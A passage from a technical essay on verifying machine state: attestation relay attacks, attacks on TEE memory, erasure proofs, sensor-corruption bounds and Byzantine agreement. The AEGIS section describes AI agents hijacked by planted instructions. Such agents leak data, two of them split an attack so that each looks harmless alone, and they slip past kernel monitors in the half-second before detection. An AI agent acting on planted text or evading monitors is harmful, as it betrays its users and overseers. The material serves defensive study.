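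One remedy is to include the machine's identity in the signed evidence. Salowey and Hanna say that this helps a lot, but they prefer to tie the evidence to a single connection. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, gives both ends of a connection a value that is unique to it. The trusted component on the laptop includes this value in its answer. Suppose the value is 51 for the infected laptop's connection to the company and 87 for the clean laptop's connection to the attacker. The clean laptop's answer contains 87, so the company's server, which expects 51, rejects it. The attacker can't change 87 to 51 without invalidating the signature.

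This works only if the attacker can't give both connections the same value. So for one version of the method, Salowey and Hanna require a key exchange in which both ends contribute to the connection's secret. If one end could choose the secret alone, the attacker could copy it from one connection to the other.

To detect relayed quotes, Goldman and colleagues propose recording the server's TLS certificate in the TPM's log. A relayed quote then contains the healthy server's certificate, which doesn't match the one the client received. A thief who has stolen the server's private TLS key could still impersonate the server. Goldman and colleagues therefore add a certificate that links the server's domain name to its TPM key, so the thief would need the chip as well.

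Relay attacks are still a problem. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) discusses CVE-2026-33697, a high-severity flaw in protocols that combine TLS with attestation. An attacker could open a session with a genuine machine, reuse the information that identified that session in a second session with the user, and read both. Sakurai argues that protocols are much safer if they bind the server's certificate as well as a nonce, because the attacker then needs a leaked private key.

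Sakurai also describes a diversion attack, in which somebody secretly redirects a connection from one machine to another running identical software. If servers A and B run the same software, the agent that wants to delete B could inspect B while believing it had inspected A, and then delete the only good copy of the customer records. The inventory that links each server to its key would expose the switch.

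### A genuine answer from the past

A nonce prevents replay only if the verifier compares the nonce in the quote with the one it sent. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found that Project Veraison, a widely known open-source verifier, did not make this comparison. Veraison is a reference implementation, which others can use as a model for their own software. Its general framework handles the exchange, and a separate module, called a scheme, checks the evidence from each kind of device.

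Sokolov sent Veraison quotes from a TPM emulated in software. Veraison accepted a correct quote and rejected both one with a changed measurement and one in which Sokolov had altered a single byte. But it also accepted an old quote in a new session, because its TPM scheme checked the signature and the register values without reading the nonce in the quote.

The framework copied the new session's nonce into the final result, so anyone reading the result would see the right nonce and might wrongly assume that Veraison had checked it. An attacker who saved one good quote before taking over a server could keep presenting it as long as the server's key and the approved values stayed the same.

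Sokolov read the source code of Veraison's other TPM scheme and found the same omission. The three schemes Sokolov examined for other hardware all made the comparison. The fault is in the verifier, so the emulated TPM doesn't weaken the finding.

The fix is one line of code that passes the quote's nonce to Veraison's policy stage, and a short policy that compares that nonce with the session's. With both in place, Veraison accepted a quote in its original session and rejected the same quote in a later one.

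Sokolov reported the gap on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor submitted a change that passes the nonce on and adds replay tests, and a maintainer approved it. The change doesn't include Sokolov's policy, so an operator may still have to supply the comparison. Operators of any verifier can test for this gap by resubmitting a valid quote in a new session.

### When the root of trust fails

All these checks assume the attacker can't sign false evidence. In confidential computing, this depends on the processor protecting its secrets even when they pass through ordinary memory modules. Between late 2024 and late 2025, researchers published four attacks that broke this protection.

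*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) presented the first attack, and cysecstream (2026) reproduces the research team's summary of its successor, Battering RAM. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* covers the third, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth. Shen and Qin (2026) added an attack that needs no physical access. In the table, SGX is Intel's technology for enclaves, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

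| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | One-time access to a memory module | About $10 | SEV-SNP attestation |
| Battering RAM | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | About $50 | SEV-SNP attestation, SGX memory protection and a key behind SGX attestation |
| WireTap | Physical access to a server that uses SGX | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
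| TEE.fail | Physical access to a server with newer DDR5 memory, and an altered operating system | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX attestation, and secret keys inside SEV-SNP virtual machines |
| Shen and Qin's attack | Control of the host's software and firmware | None | Attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors |

At these prices, more people can afford to mount a physical attack. Chuang and colleagues, who built their equipment from second-hand parts, report that earlier work put the cost at around $170,000. The TEE.fail attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. BadRAM may not always require physical access. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) reports that software alone could carry it out on machines whose manufacturer had left the memory settings unlocked.

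AMD answered BadRAM with firmware that checks the memory configuration at start-up, according to CyberInsider. Battering RAM gets past that check because it behaves normally until the machine is running. The chipmakers have not offered a similar fix for the later physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation, for the same reason.

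Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update. These processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted, which leaks information to anyone who can observe the memory. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes, compared with up to a terabyte now.

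The makers' answer is consistent with the threat models for confidential computing, which Keysight (2025) notes have always excluded physical attacks. But many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the server's operator, who has physical access. For them, the exclusion removes much of the protection they thought they were paying for.

An attacker can use a key stolen from one machine to fake an attestation for another. The WireTap researchers say their stolen keys let an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code unprotected (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). With a key from a fully updated Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign any report they liked. They also passed off an attestation from an NVIDIA graphics processor in a different computer as their own, which let them pass the check while running work without protection. If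 the verifier accepts any genuine chip, an attacker therefore only has to break into one machine of the right type, perhaps bought for the purpose, and doesn't have to touch the server that an agent wants to check.

The best available defence against reports forged with a stolen key is to accept only particular chips. Each of these processors has a unique identifier, which the maker's certificates tie to its signing key. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that runs a machine issues its own certificate for that identifier. The verifier checks the attestation and then looks for a matching certificate. A forged report still carries the identifier of the machine that the key came from, so if the key came from the attacker's own machine, there is no matching certificate and the report fails the second check. That check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. Intel and AMD have comparable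 schemes, but each covers only its maker's processors.

Sakurai's scheme moves the trust to the organisation's locks and staff, and it doesn't protect against an insider who attacks an approved machine. It also doesn't prevent Shen and Qin's attack, because an intruder who controls the software and firmware of an approved host could extract its secret without entering the building. Reports forged with that secret would carry an approved identifier and could claim any firmware version, including the newest.

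AMD published a security notice in May 2026 about the first stage of that attack. AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need to act on the second stage, which extracts the secret, because the attacker must first exploit a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. That answer is weak because the flaw is in start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture, and Shen and Qin showed that an attacker can still use it. A cautious verifier could refuse EPYC Milan processors for work where a forged report would do serious harm.

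A separate TPM chip keeps its keys out of the computer's main memory, so these memory attacks don't extract them. But TPMs have failed in other ways. Sakurai cites TPM-Fail, a 2020 attack that needed no physical access.

### Attesting what an AI agent does

An AI agent can pass attestation and then follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a data file. Li and colleagues call this a hijacked authorised agent. Their example is a supercomputer, where many users share storage. The agent has a legitimate user's permissions, and it can leak data inside its encrypted traffic to the company that runs its language model.

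Their proposal, AEGIS, checks the agent's actions instead:

1. Before a job starts, a profile sets out which files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, how much data it may send, and whether it may share data with other agents. A person can write the profile or choose a template, or a language model can derive it from the task description.
2. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job.
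3. A monitor in each computer's kernel records the files the agent opens, the connections it makes and the programs it starts.
4. Every second, the monitoring software signs this record and sends it to a central verifier.
5. The verifier compares the record with the profile and with the records of other agents. If it finds a violation, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its access to storage, suspend it or end it.

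Comparing agents is useful because two hijacked agents can split an attack between them, and each may look harmless alone. For example, one can copy private data to a shared folder and the other can send it out.

AEGIS limits how long a hijacked agent can keep acting, but doesn't stop its first harmful action. Li and colleagues ran four kinds of attack three times each, and AEGIS detected every one after a median of about half a second. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. A typical secret key takes only 32 bytes, and half a second is long enough to delete a database.

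The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. In tests that only repeated one operation, the monitoring made opening files 24% slower and reading them 28% slower. Ordinary jobs would slow down less, and most of the simulated workloads slowed by under 5%.

The evidence for AEGIS's accuracy is limited. The team devised the four attacks itself, and in a controlled version of the test AEGIS missed one of them unless it also searched for known attack phrases. It raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but even a false-alarm rate of 7% per action would produce that result about one time in twenty. AEGIS also depends on the kernel and the monitoring software being sound, and measured boot can support that assumption only at start-up.

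Sokolov's software protects the record of an agent's action by hashing the outcome and sending the hash to a TPM register, so a quote covers it. When Sokolov substituted a different outcome, the register no longer matched the approved value and Veraison rejected the quote. As with signed telemetry, this check shows that nobody has swapped the recorded outcome, but it doesn't show that the record was true.

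Even when an agent's conduct is attested, people still have to decide what the agent should be allowed to do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile, and recommend human review where the stakes are high. Pasquini and colleagues misled repair agents with false log entries. A repair agent has to be able to install software and restore earlier versions. If planted text leads it to restore a version with a known security hole, it uses a permitted tool on a permitted server, so the verifier finds no violation. To catch this, the profile would have to list the acceptable versions, and somebody would have to keep that list current.

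### Which gaps matter against each adversary

| Adversary | Gaps that matter most | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Honest faults only | Approved software may be faulty or wrongly configured, and a saved result may be out of date | Testing what the machine does, and requesting a new quote |
| Outside writer | Approved software, including an AI agent, may act on planted text | Limits on the agent's actions |
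| Operating-system attacker | The attacker may have arrived after start-up, and may relay or replay a good quote | Run-time evidence from outside the operating system, binding to the connection, and a nonce check that somebody has tested |
| Physical attacker | The attacker may have the signing key | Accepting only listed chips in guarded buildings |

The last two rows are not sharply separated, because Shen and Qin's attack gives someone who controls only a host's software a power that usually requires physical access. An agent that relies on a confidential virtual machine therefore has to consider who controls the host as well as who controls the virtual machine's operating system.

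## Can an agent bring a machine to a known state without believing it?

An agent that can't find out what state a machine is in may still be able to put it in a known one. A volume knob with ten positions is at its lowest setting after nine clicks down, wherever it started, so the person turning it doesn't need to look. Mathematicians call a sequence of actions that leads to the same state from any starting state a reset word, and they have studied how long reset words need to be since the 1960s.

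### Commands that work from any starting state

*List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds* (Volkov, 2025) defines reset words for finite automata. A finite automaton is an idealised machine with a fixed set of states and commands, in which each command takes each state to one next state. A reset word is a sequence of commands that brings the machine to the same state whatever state it started in.

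Suppose a machine has four states, numbered 0 to 3, and two commands. Command *a* adds one to the state, with 3 going round to 0. Command *b* moves 3 to 0 and leaves the other states alone. An agent that doesn't know the state sends *b aaa b aaa b*:

| Commands sent | Started in 0 | Started in 1 | Started in 2 | Started in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| then *aaa* | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
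| then *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| then *aaa* | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| then *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After nine commands, the machine is in state 0 whatever its starting state. Each *b* merges two possible states, and the three *a* commands before the next *b* move another two into position. Merging as early as possible makes the sequence longer. After the first *b*, the agent could send *aa* and then *b*, which leaves two possible states one command sooner. But those states are 0 and 2, on opposite sides of the cycle, so the whole sequence takes ten commands.

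Jan Černý proved that this machine needs nine commands and that its *n*-state version needs (*n* − 1)². The Černý conjecture holds that no *n*-state automaton with a reset word needs more. It was still open in November 2026, when *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata* (Fernau and Rystsov, 2026) suggested a way to narrow the search for a counterexample. Avraham Trahtman had posted several claimed proofs, but told Volkov in February 2024 that the latest contained an error. The best proven upper bound is about 0.1654*n*³, according to *Synchronizing Automata* (Szykuła, 2026). For 100 states, that is roughly 165,000 commands, compared with a conjectured 9,801.

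Some machines have no reset word. For example, if a machine's only button toggles a light, no number of presses will leave the light in the same state whether it started on or off. A reset word must include a command that takes two different states to the same one, which erases the information about which of them the machine was in. Burgess and Couch's absolute change merges states this way in a single step.

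An agent can find out in advance whether a reset word exists. Szykuła describes a test that checks whether each pair of states can merge. A machine with 30 states has only 435 pairs, but more than a billion sets of possible states. Finding the shortest reset word is much harder, and no known method is fast in every case.

A complete reset may also be more than the agent needs. Szykuła discusses avoiding words, which are command sequences that ensure only that the machine is not in one particular state. In the four-state example, *baaa* rules out state 2. If state 2 is the only one in which a restart would do damage, the agent can send those four commands and then restart the machine. A complete reset is also unnecessary if trustworthy evidence leaves only states 0 and 1, because *aaab* is then enough to reach state 0.

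Two different machines that receive the same commands can share a reset word. Fernau and Rystsov show that the agent can send the first machine's reset word followed by the second's. The second word may move the first machine out of its reset state, but the agent knows that state and can calculate where the machine ends up.

AI researchers call the same idea sensorless, or conformant, planning. The planner starts with every possible state, works out what each action would do to all of them, and stops when every remaining state meets the goal. This is the possible-states test applied to a series of actions. The goal may include many states, so a plan can exist even when a reset word does not. In *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, Erdmann and Mason (1988) applied the idea to a robot that tilted a tray in a planned sequence to bring a part into a known orientation without looking at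 it.

### Rebuilding a server from an image

The nearest equivalent for a server is to rebuild it from an image, a file containing a copy of a complete disk, including the operating system and programs. Unlike a convergent tool, a rebuild doesn't read the existing disk, so a false reading can't affect the result.

But a reset word works only if the machine carries out the commands. Suppose the four-state machine has a fifth state, X, in which an attacker has taken over and neither command has any effect. A machine that starts in X stays there, and one that starts in 0 never gets there, so no sequence of commands brings both to the same state, and the five-state machine has no reset word. If the machine in state X also returns the replies a healthy machine would, the agent will believe its nine commands worked.

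The agent should therefore send the rebuild request to the hosting provider, as it would a shutdown request. It also needs to take some precautions:

- It checks the image's hash against one from a source the old server couldn't alter.
- It confirms with the provider that the old server has stopped, and gives the new one new keys so that the old one can't impersonate it.
- It closes the security hole that let the attacker in, because the image may contain the same hole.

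A quote from the new server's TPM can then show which software it started.

Restarting the old server is a much weaker remedy, because it reloads whatever is on the disk and may not clear the working memory. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) explains that a small device needs hardware support to guarantee that a restart erases all its memory. Without that support, a secret key could remain in memory if the device restarted partway through an attestation.

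### Proofs of secure erasure

Many small devices, such as sensors, have neither a hosting provider nor a security chip. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed a way to make such a device show that it has overwritten its memory. The verifier gives the device so much data to store that there is no room left for malware:

1. The verifier sends enough fresh random data to fill the memory.
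2. The device writes the data over everything it has stored.
3. The device computes a keyed code over all the data, using the last part to arrive as the key, and returns the code.
4. The verifier computes the same code from its own copy and compares the two.

The key has to arrive last. If the device had it from the start, malware could process and discard each piece of data as it came in, and would never need the full memory.

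Suppose the device has 64 KB of memory and malware occupies 1 KB of it. The random message is 524,288 bits long, but the malware has only 516,096 bits in which to store it. Those bits can hold at most 2⁵¹⁶⁰⁹⁶ different contents, while there are 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸ equally likely messages. Each memory content lets the malware reproduce only one message, so its chance of reproducing the whole message is at most one in 2⁸¹⁹². If the answer is a 256-bit code, guessing the code is easier, but the chance of guessing correctly is still only one in 2²⁵⁶.

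The data has to be random for this argument to work. *Remote Attestation* (2021) describes erasure as a kind of software update in which the verifier sends zeros. That description is reasonable if a trusted component writes the zeros. Without one, malware could store "64 KB of zeros" in a few bytes, calculate the right answer and leave the rest of its code in place.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

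- The verifier knows how much memory the device has, including any in attached parts.
- The device has a small program in read-only memory that receives the data and computes the answer, and nobody has altered it.
- Almost no memory is left over. The computation needs some working space, and malware small enough to fit in it might survive.
- The device gets no outside help.

The last assumption is the hardest to guarantee. Malware could forward the random data to another computer, which would store it and send back the right code. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) reports that this trivially defeats such protocols, and that most of them assume the device is isolated. Someone may be able to isolate it by unplugging a cable or putting it in a box that blocks radio signals.

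*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) found that nobody had proved an erasure protocol secure under the standard model of an attacker who controls the network. Bursuc and colleagues later developed three protocols and proved them secure even when the device has outside accomplices.

A verifier can limit how far away a device's helper could be by asking short, unpredictable questions and requiring quick answers. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 metres in a microsecond. If the deadline leaves only a microsecond to spare, a helper more than 150 metres away can't receive a question and reply in time. But the verifier also has to be near the device, since messages to another country would take thousands of times longer than a microsecond.

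If the device passes, the verifier still has to install working software. It can save time by using an encrypted copy of the new software as the random data, then sending the decryption key once the device answers correctly. The program in read-only memory then decrypts and starts the software.

The method makes more sense for small devices than for cloud servers. Sending 64 KB over a 250-kilobit-per-second radio link takes about two seconds. For a server with 64 GB of memory and a 2 TB disk, the transfer would take about 4.6 hours on a one-gigabit connection. The server would also need to be isolated, and a provider that can isolate a virtual server can usually replace it.

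### Checking memory against the clock

Erasing a device's memory also destroys any useful data in it. Timing-based checks are meant to show that the existing contents are correct without replacing them. In SWATT, which Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues published in 2004, the device computes a checksum, a short value that depends on the contents of its memory. Just before the check, the verifier sends a secret starting value that determines the order in which the device must read its memory. Because malware can't predict that order, it can't prepare the answer in advance.

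Malware could keep a copy of the original code and use it whenever the checksum reads memory that the malware has altered. But it must first test whether each read falls in that memory, which takes time. Suppose an uninfected device needs 23 processor cycles for each read and the test adds 3. On an 8 MHz processor, a million reads take 2.875 seconds on the uninfected device and 3.25 seconds on the infected one, so the verifier rejects an answer that arrives 0.375 seconds late.

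Network delays can easily vary by that much. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* cites an argument that methods relying on tight timing are hardly usable for remote attestation. A longer check helps, since ten million reads would widen the gap to 3.75 seconds while the network's variation stayed about the same. It doesn't help if a faster computer calculates the answer for the device. The device also can't do its normal work during the check.

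Pioneer, from Seshadri, Luk and colleagues (2005), used timing to check code on an ordinary PC. Its checksum program checks its own code and the state of the processor, then hashes and runs a program the verifier chose. The verifier needs to know exactly which processor the PC has, because a faster one could do the attacker's extra work and still return the checksum on time.

*On the Difficulty of Software-Based Attestation of Embedded Devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon, Perito and Soriente, 2009) presents two attacks on timing-based checks. In the first, malware uses fragments of legitimate code already on the device to move out of program memory before the check and return afterwards. In the second, malware compresses the legitimate program to make room for itself, then decompresses the parts that the checksum needs. The second attack works because ordinary programs, unlike random data,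 can be compressed.

Perrig and van Doorn replied in a paper titled as a refutation, denying that the attacks broke the designs they had helped develop. Castelluccia and colleagues then defended their results. The dispute shows that a timing-based check must cover every place where code can hide, and that its designers must know that no attacker can write a faster program than the ones they considered. Perito and Tsudik's method avoids the second requirement, since malware that has discarded random data can't recover it by working faster.

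Malware can also move during a check. The 2021 *Remote Attestation* review describes a defence in which the device measures blocks of memory in random order. Suppose the 64 KB device has 64 blocks, and malware that occupies one block jumps to a random block before each measurement. It escapes any one measurement with probability 63/64, and all 64 with probability (63/64)⁶⁴, or about 37%. Its chance of escaping ten complete rounds is about one in 24,000.

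That calculation assumes the malware can't detect which blocks the device has already measured. If it can, it can move into a finished block after the first measurement and stay there for the rest of the round, which gives it about a 98% chance of avoiding detection. If it can also read the order in advance, it can avoid detection every time. Keeping the order hidden requires a measuring program that malware can't read, and so usually some protected hardware.

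### Trust without secrets

Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, set out to prove that malware can't produce the answer in the available time and memory. Their method works without a secret in the machine or a trusted chip, and it assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power. It requires a trusted verifier next to the machine, a source of truly random numbers, and exact specifications for the machine's processor and device controllers.

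The machine treats its memory contents as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates the polynomial at a random value, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime number. For example, if the memory contains 3, 5 and 2, the polynomial is 3 + 5*x* + 2*x*². If *x* = 4 and the prime is 13, the machine multiplies 2 by 4 and adds 5, which gives 13, or a remainder of 0. It then multiplies by 4 and adds 3, so the answer is 3. If malware had changed the 5 to a 6, the answer would be 7. The full method also mixes fresh random numbers into the coefficients.

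This way of evaluating a polynomial, called Horner's rule, takes one multiplication and one addition for each coefficient after the first. Gligor and Woo prove that, in their model of a computer, no other program can match it in both time and memory. Malware therefore has to answer late, use more memory than the machine has, or risk a wrong answer. If the answer is correct and on time, the verifier can conclude that the machine contains only what the verifier chose, with a small and calculable chance of error.

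The proof rules out a faster attack on the checksum, but only for the machine in the model. Real processors have caches and variable clock speeds, which make exact timing harder. If somebody has secretly installed a faster processor or extra memory, the limits in the proof no longer apply. A cloud customer usually can't meet the conditions, because the customer is far from the machine and doesn't have its complete specifications.

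### What a reset leaves behind

A reset can destroy the data an agent is trying to protect. In the example of servers A and B, rebuilding B on the same disk could erase the only good copy of the customer records, so the agent should use a new disk and keep the old one. It then has to decide which old files to copy across. Restoring everything could bring the malware back, and even a plain text log could contain a false explanation like the ones Pasquini and colleagues planted. The agent can't use an image to check whether last week's orders are genuine, because an image only shows what the programs should be.

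Replacing a disk's contents also leaves the firmware in other parts unchanged. Disk controllers, network cards and remote-management chips often have their own processors and memory. Malware that survives the rebuild in a network card may be able to attack the new operating system. Rewriting the card's firmware helps only if something other than the infected firmware controls the process. Otherwise the card can report a successful update but keep the old code, and somebody may have to replace the card.

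Some effects are outside the machine. Rebuilding a shop's server won't take back a refund or an email, and it can't erase the copy of the customer records that a thief has taken. Fernau and Rystsov prove that two automata receiving the same commands have a shared reset word only if each has one of its own. The thief either has the records or doesn't, and none of the agent's commands can change that. This two-state system therefore has no reset word, so the server and the thief's copy together have none either.

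The agent can still make some stolen information less useful. If the old server held a password for the payment service, the agent can ask the service to cancel that password and issue a new one. It should do this even without evidence of theft, because rebuilding the server leaves the old password valid.

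## How many independent observers does it take to expose a false report?

Stuxnet, malware written to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, forged reports from physical machines. The plant enriches uranium gas in centrifuges, whose fast-spinning rotors can break if the gas pressure or speed is too high. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs two separate attacks from the malware's code.

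The earlier attack raised the pressure in the centrifuges by closing valves so that gas kept flowing in but couldn't get out. To hide this, the malware, which ran on the plant's main industrial controllers, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them in a loop to the control-room screens. Each group of centrifuges also had an exhaust valve with its own pressure controller, which should have released the gas. But the main controllers had a data link to these smaller ones, and Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware used it to change their calibration so that any pressure registered as normal.

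The later attack, from 2009, raised the rotors' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes. Langner found that it suspended the program that updated the speed readings, so a display would have kept showing the last normal value. Most accounts say instead that it replayed recorded readings, as the earlier attack did. In another run, it slowed the rotors almost to a stop and then sped them up again. Langner thinks staff should have been able to hear this if they had taken off their protective headsets. How much damage Stuxnet did remains unclear.

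The pressure controllers were separate devices, but the attacker could reach them through the main controllers. The malware could not change what a person in the hall heard. An extra observer helps only if the attacker doesn't control it too, so the number an agent needs depends on how many the attacker might control.

### Counting sensors

Suppose several sensors measure the same fixed quantity without error, and an attacker controls at most *s* of them. With *s* + 1 sensors, at least one gives the correct reading, so any false reading will disagree with it. The disagreement shows that a reading is false, but not which one. If one thermometer shows 20°C and another shows 35°C, the agent knows only that one of them is wrong.

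If an attacker can corrupt up to *s* sensors, recovering the true value takes 2*s* + 1 sensors. At least *s* + 1 of them then give the true value, so the majority is right. For example, if three thermometers read 20, 20 and 35 and at most one is corrupted, the true temperature is 20. With only 2*s* sensors, half could report 20 and half 35, and there would be no way to tell from the readings which half the attacker controlled.

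These guarantees fail if *s* is too low. If the attacker controls two of the three thermometers, the majority is wrong. The agent can still detect the attack, but only if it treats the one reading that differs as a warning instead of discarding it.

Suppose an agent wants to delete server B and asks other machines whether an intact copy of every customer record exists elsewhere. If at most one of those machines is corrupted, two are enough to prevent an unsafe deletion, as long as the agent deletes B only when both report that the copies exist. But a corrupted machine can then block a safe deletion forever by reporting that they don't. With three machines and a majority vote, one corrupted machine can neither cause an unsafe deletion nor block a safe one.

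Real sensors also have random errors, so a disagreement between them may not mean an attack. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) considers three noisy sensors, one of which may be corrupted. Its method searches for a pair of sensors whose readings, over a long enough period, fit the estimate computed from that pair alone. An attacker can still make changes too small to distinguish from noise, but these can't make the estimate much worse than one from the uncorrupted sensors alone. No method can guarantee a much better estimate, because the attacker could make the corrupted sensor send only zeros, leaving just the other two to estimate from.

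### When the state changes

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) extends the count to secure state estimation, where the system changes over time according to known linear equations. An agent can recover the state despite *s* corrupted sensors if and only if the remaining readings still determine the state no matter which 2*s* sensors are removed.

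To see why, suppose that only 2*s* sensors would respond differently to two states, A and B. In state A, the attacker corrupts half of those sensors to give the readings expected in B. In state B, the attacker corrupts the other half to give the readings expected in A. Both states then produce the same readings, so the agent can't tell them apart.

For example, an agent might want to know how much data is stored on a disk that is filling at a constant rate, and what that rate is. Three sensors measure the amount and two measure only the rate. The agent can calculate the rate from two successive amount readings, but it can't calculate the amount from rate readings alone. If it removes any two sensors, at least one amount sensor remains, so it can tolerate one corrupted sensor. If it removes four, only a rate sensor may be left, so it can't tolerate two corrupted sensors. Five sensors would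 be enough to tolerate two corrupted ones if they all measured the same fixed quantity.

No system can tolerate the corruption of half its sensors or more, as *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) also notes. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems can tolerate any number below half. Systems whose equations contain special values, such as exact zeros, can be exceptions, and exact zeros are common in systems that people design. The disk is an exception because its rate sensors don't respond to the amount at all. To find the limit for a particular system, an engineer may have to test every subset of its sensors, and 20 sensors have more than a million subsets.

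Fawzi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) proves that the maximum stays the same even if the attacker keeps switching sensors. The need for known linear equations is a bigger obstacle for server management. A disk filling up may follow such equations for a while, but no equation predicts when an intruder will take over an operating system.

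### Catching a replay with a random signal

An agent can sometimes detect replayed readings even without an uncorrupted sensor. In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal to a machine's control commands. Much like a nonce, the signal is new each time, so recorded readings can't respond to it as live ones do.

Suppose a controller randomly sets a heater's target temperature 0.2 degrees above or below its usual value each minute, and the sensor has a typical random error of 1 degree. The checker multiplies each minute's change in the target by the reading's deviation from the usual temperature, then averages the results. The average should be about 0.2², or 0.04, if the readings are live and the heater responds at once, and about zero if they are recorded. After 400 readings, the average has a typical error of about 0.01, so the checker can distinguish the two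 cases fairly reliably.

This moves the heater away from its best temperature. If the loss grows with the square of the deviation, changing the target by 0.4 degrees instead makes the loss four times as large, but the checker then needs only 100 readings for the same confidence.

If the plant's legitimate program had commanded small random changes in gas flow and checked whether the pressure readings responded, it might have exposed Stuxnet's pressure attack. During the attack, the program was receiving recorded readings and its commands to the valves had no effect, so the readings wouldn't have responded. But an attacker who can see the random signal and has a good model of the machine can calculate the readings to fake, and Stuxnet's designers knew the plant very well.

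An agent can test a server in a similar way by sending a random number of harmless requests each minute and checking whether the server's request counter changes accordingly. If it does, the agent can rule out a recording of last week's counter, but not a compromised server that counts requests correctly and reports false values for everything else.

### When the observers must agree with each other

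So far, a single agent has collected all the readings. Sometimes several machines have to reach the same decision without a trusted leader, and a corrupted machine can send different messages to each of the others. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, shows that if one of three machines is corrupted and their messages are unsigned, the other two can't be sure of reaching the same decision.

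Suppose a monitor reports to servers B and C whether the primary server has failed. The two servers must act on the same report, and if the monitor is honest, they must act on what it sent. B receives "failed" from the monitor, but C claims to have received "running". If C is corrupted and the monitor is honest, B must act on "failed". B sees the same messages if the monitor is corrupted and sent C "running", so it acts on "failed" in that case too. By the same reasoning, C acts on "running". B then takes over as primary while C keeps following the old one.

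Adding a fourth machine solves the problem. The monitor sends its report to three servers, each server passes what it received to the other two, and each then takes the majority of its three values. If one server is corrupted, the other two still have at least two copies of the monitor's report. If the monitor is corrupted, all three servers have the same three values and make the same decision.

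In general, tolerating *f* corrupted machines requires at least 3*f* + 1 machines in total. Suppose a method let six machines tolerate two corrupted ones. Three machines could then run the same method by each simulating two of the six. One corrupted machine would control two simulated ones, which the method tolerates, so three machines could tolerate one corrupted machine. Since that is impossible, six machines cannot tolerate two corrupted ones.

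Digital signatures lower the number of machines needed to three. If the monitor signs contradictory reports, B and C can show them to each other, conclude that the monitor is corrupted and use a default they agreed on in advance. Lamport and colleagues assume that a machine can detect when a message is missing, but on a real network the message may just be late.

If messages can be delayed without limit, signatures alone don't reduce the number of machines needed below 3*f* + 1. Of *n* machines, *f* may never reply, so the others must be able to decide after *n* − *f* replies. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* machines. At least one shared machine must be honest, or the corrupted ones could support a different decision in each group. That requires *n* − 2*f* > *f*, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

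Trusted hardware can prevent a corrupted machine from supporting both decisions. *Scalable Byzantine Consensus via Hardware-assisted Secret Sharing* (2016) describes a protected counter that numbers each message. It never gives two messages the same number, so a machine that sends two versions of message 12 is caught. The groups then need to share only one machine, whether or not it is corrupted, so 2*f* + 1 machines are enough. A tamper-proof log also works, according to *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (2024).

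| Corrupted machines | Expose a false value | Recover a fixed value | Agree despite unlimited delays | Agree, with trusted counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

CheapBFT saves work by keeping only *f* + 1 machines active in normal operation. These are enough to expose a disagreement, and the system then activates the other *f* machines to resolve it. All such savings depend on the trusted hardware, whose counters often run in protected parts of a processor like those that WireTap and similar attacks broke into.

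Machines can also agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues point out that their methods ensure only that every working computer uses the same input, even if that input is wrong. A missile defence system therefore needs several radars as well as several computers. If four servers all get the primary's status from one faulty source, they will all make the same mistake.

### Shared causes

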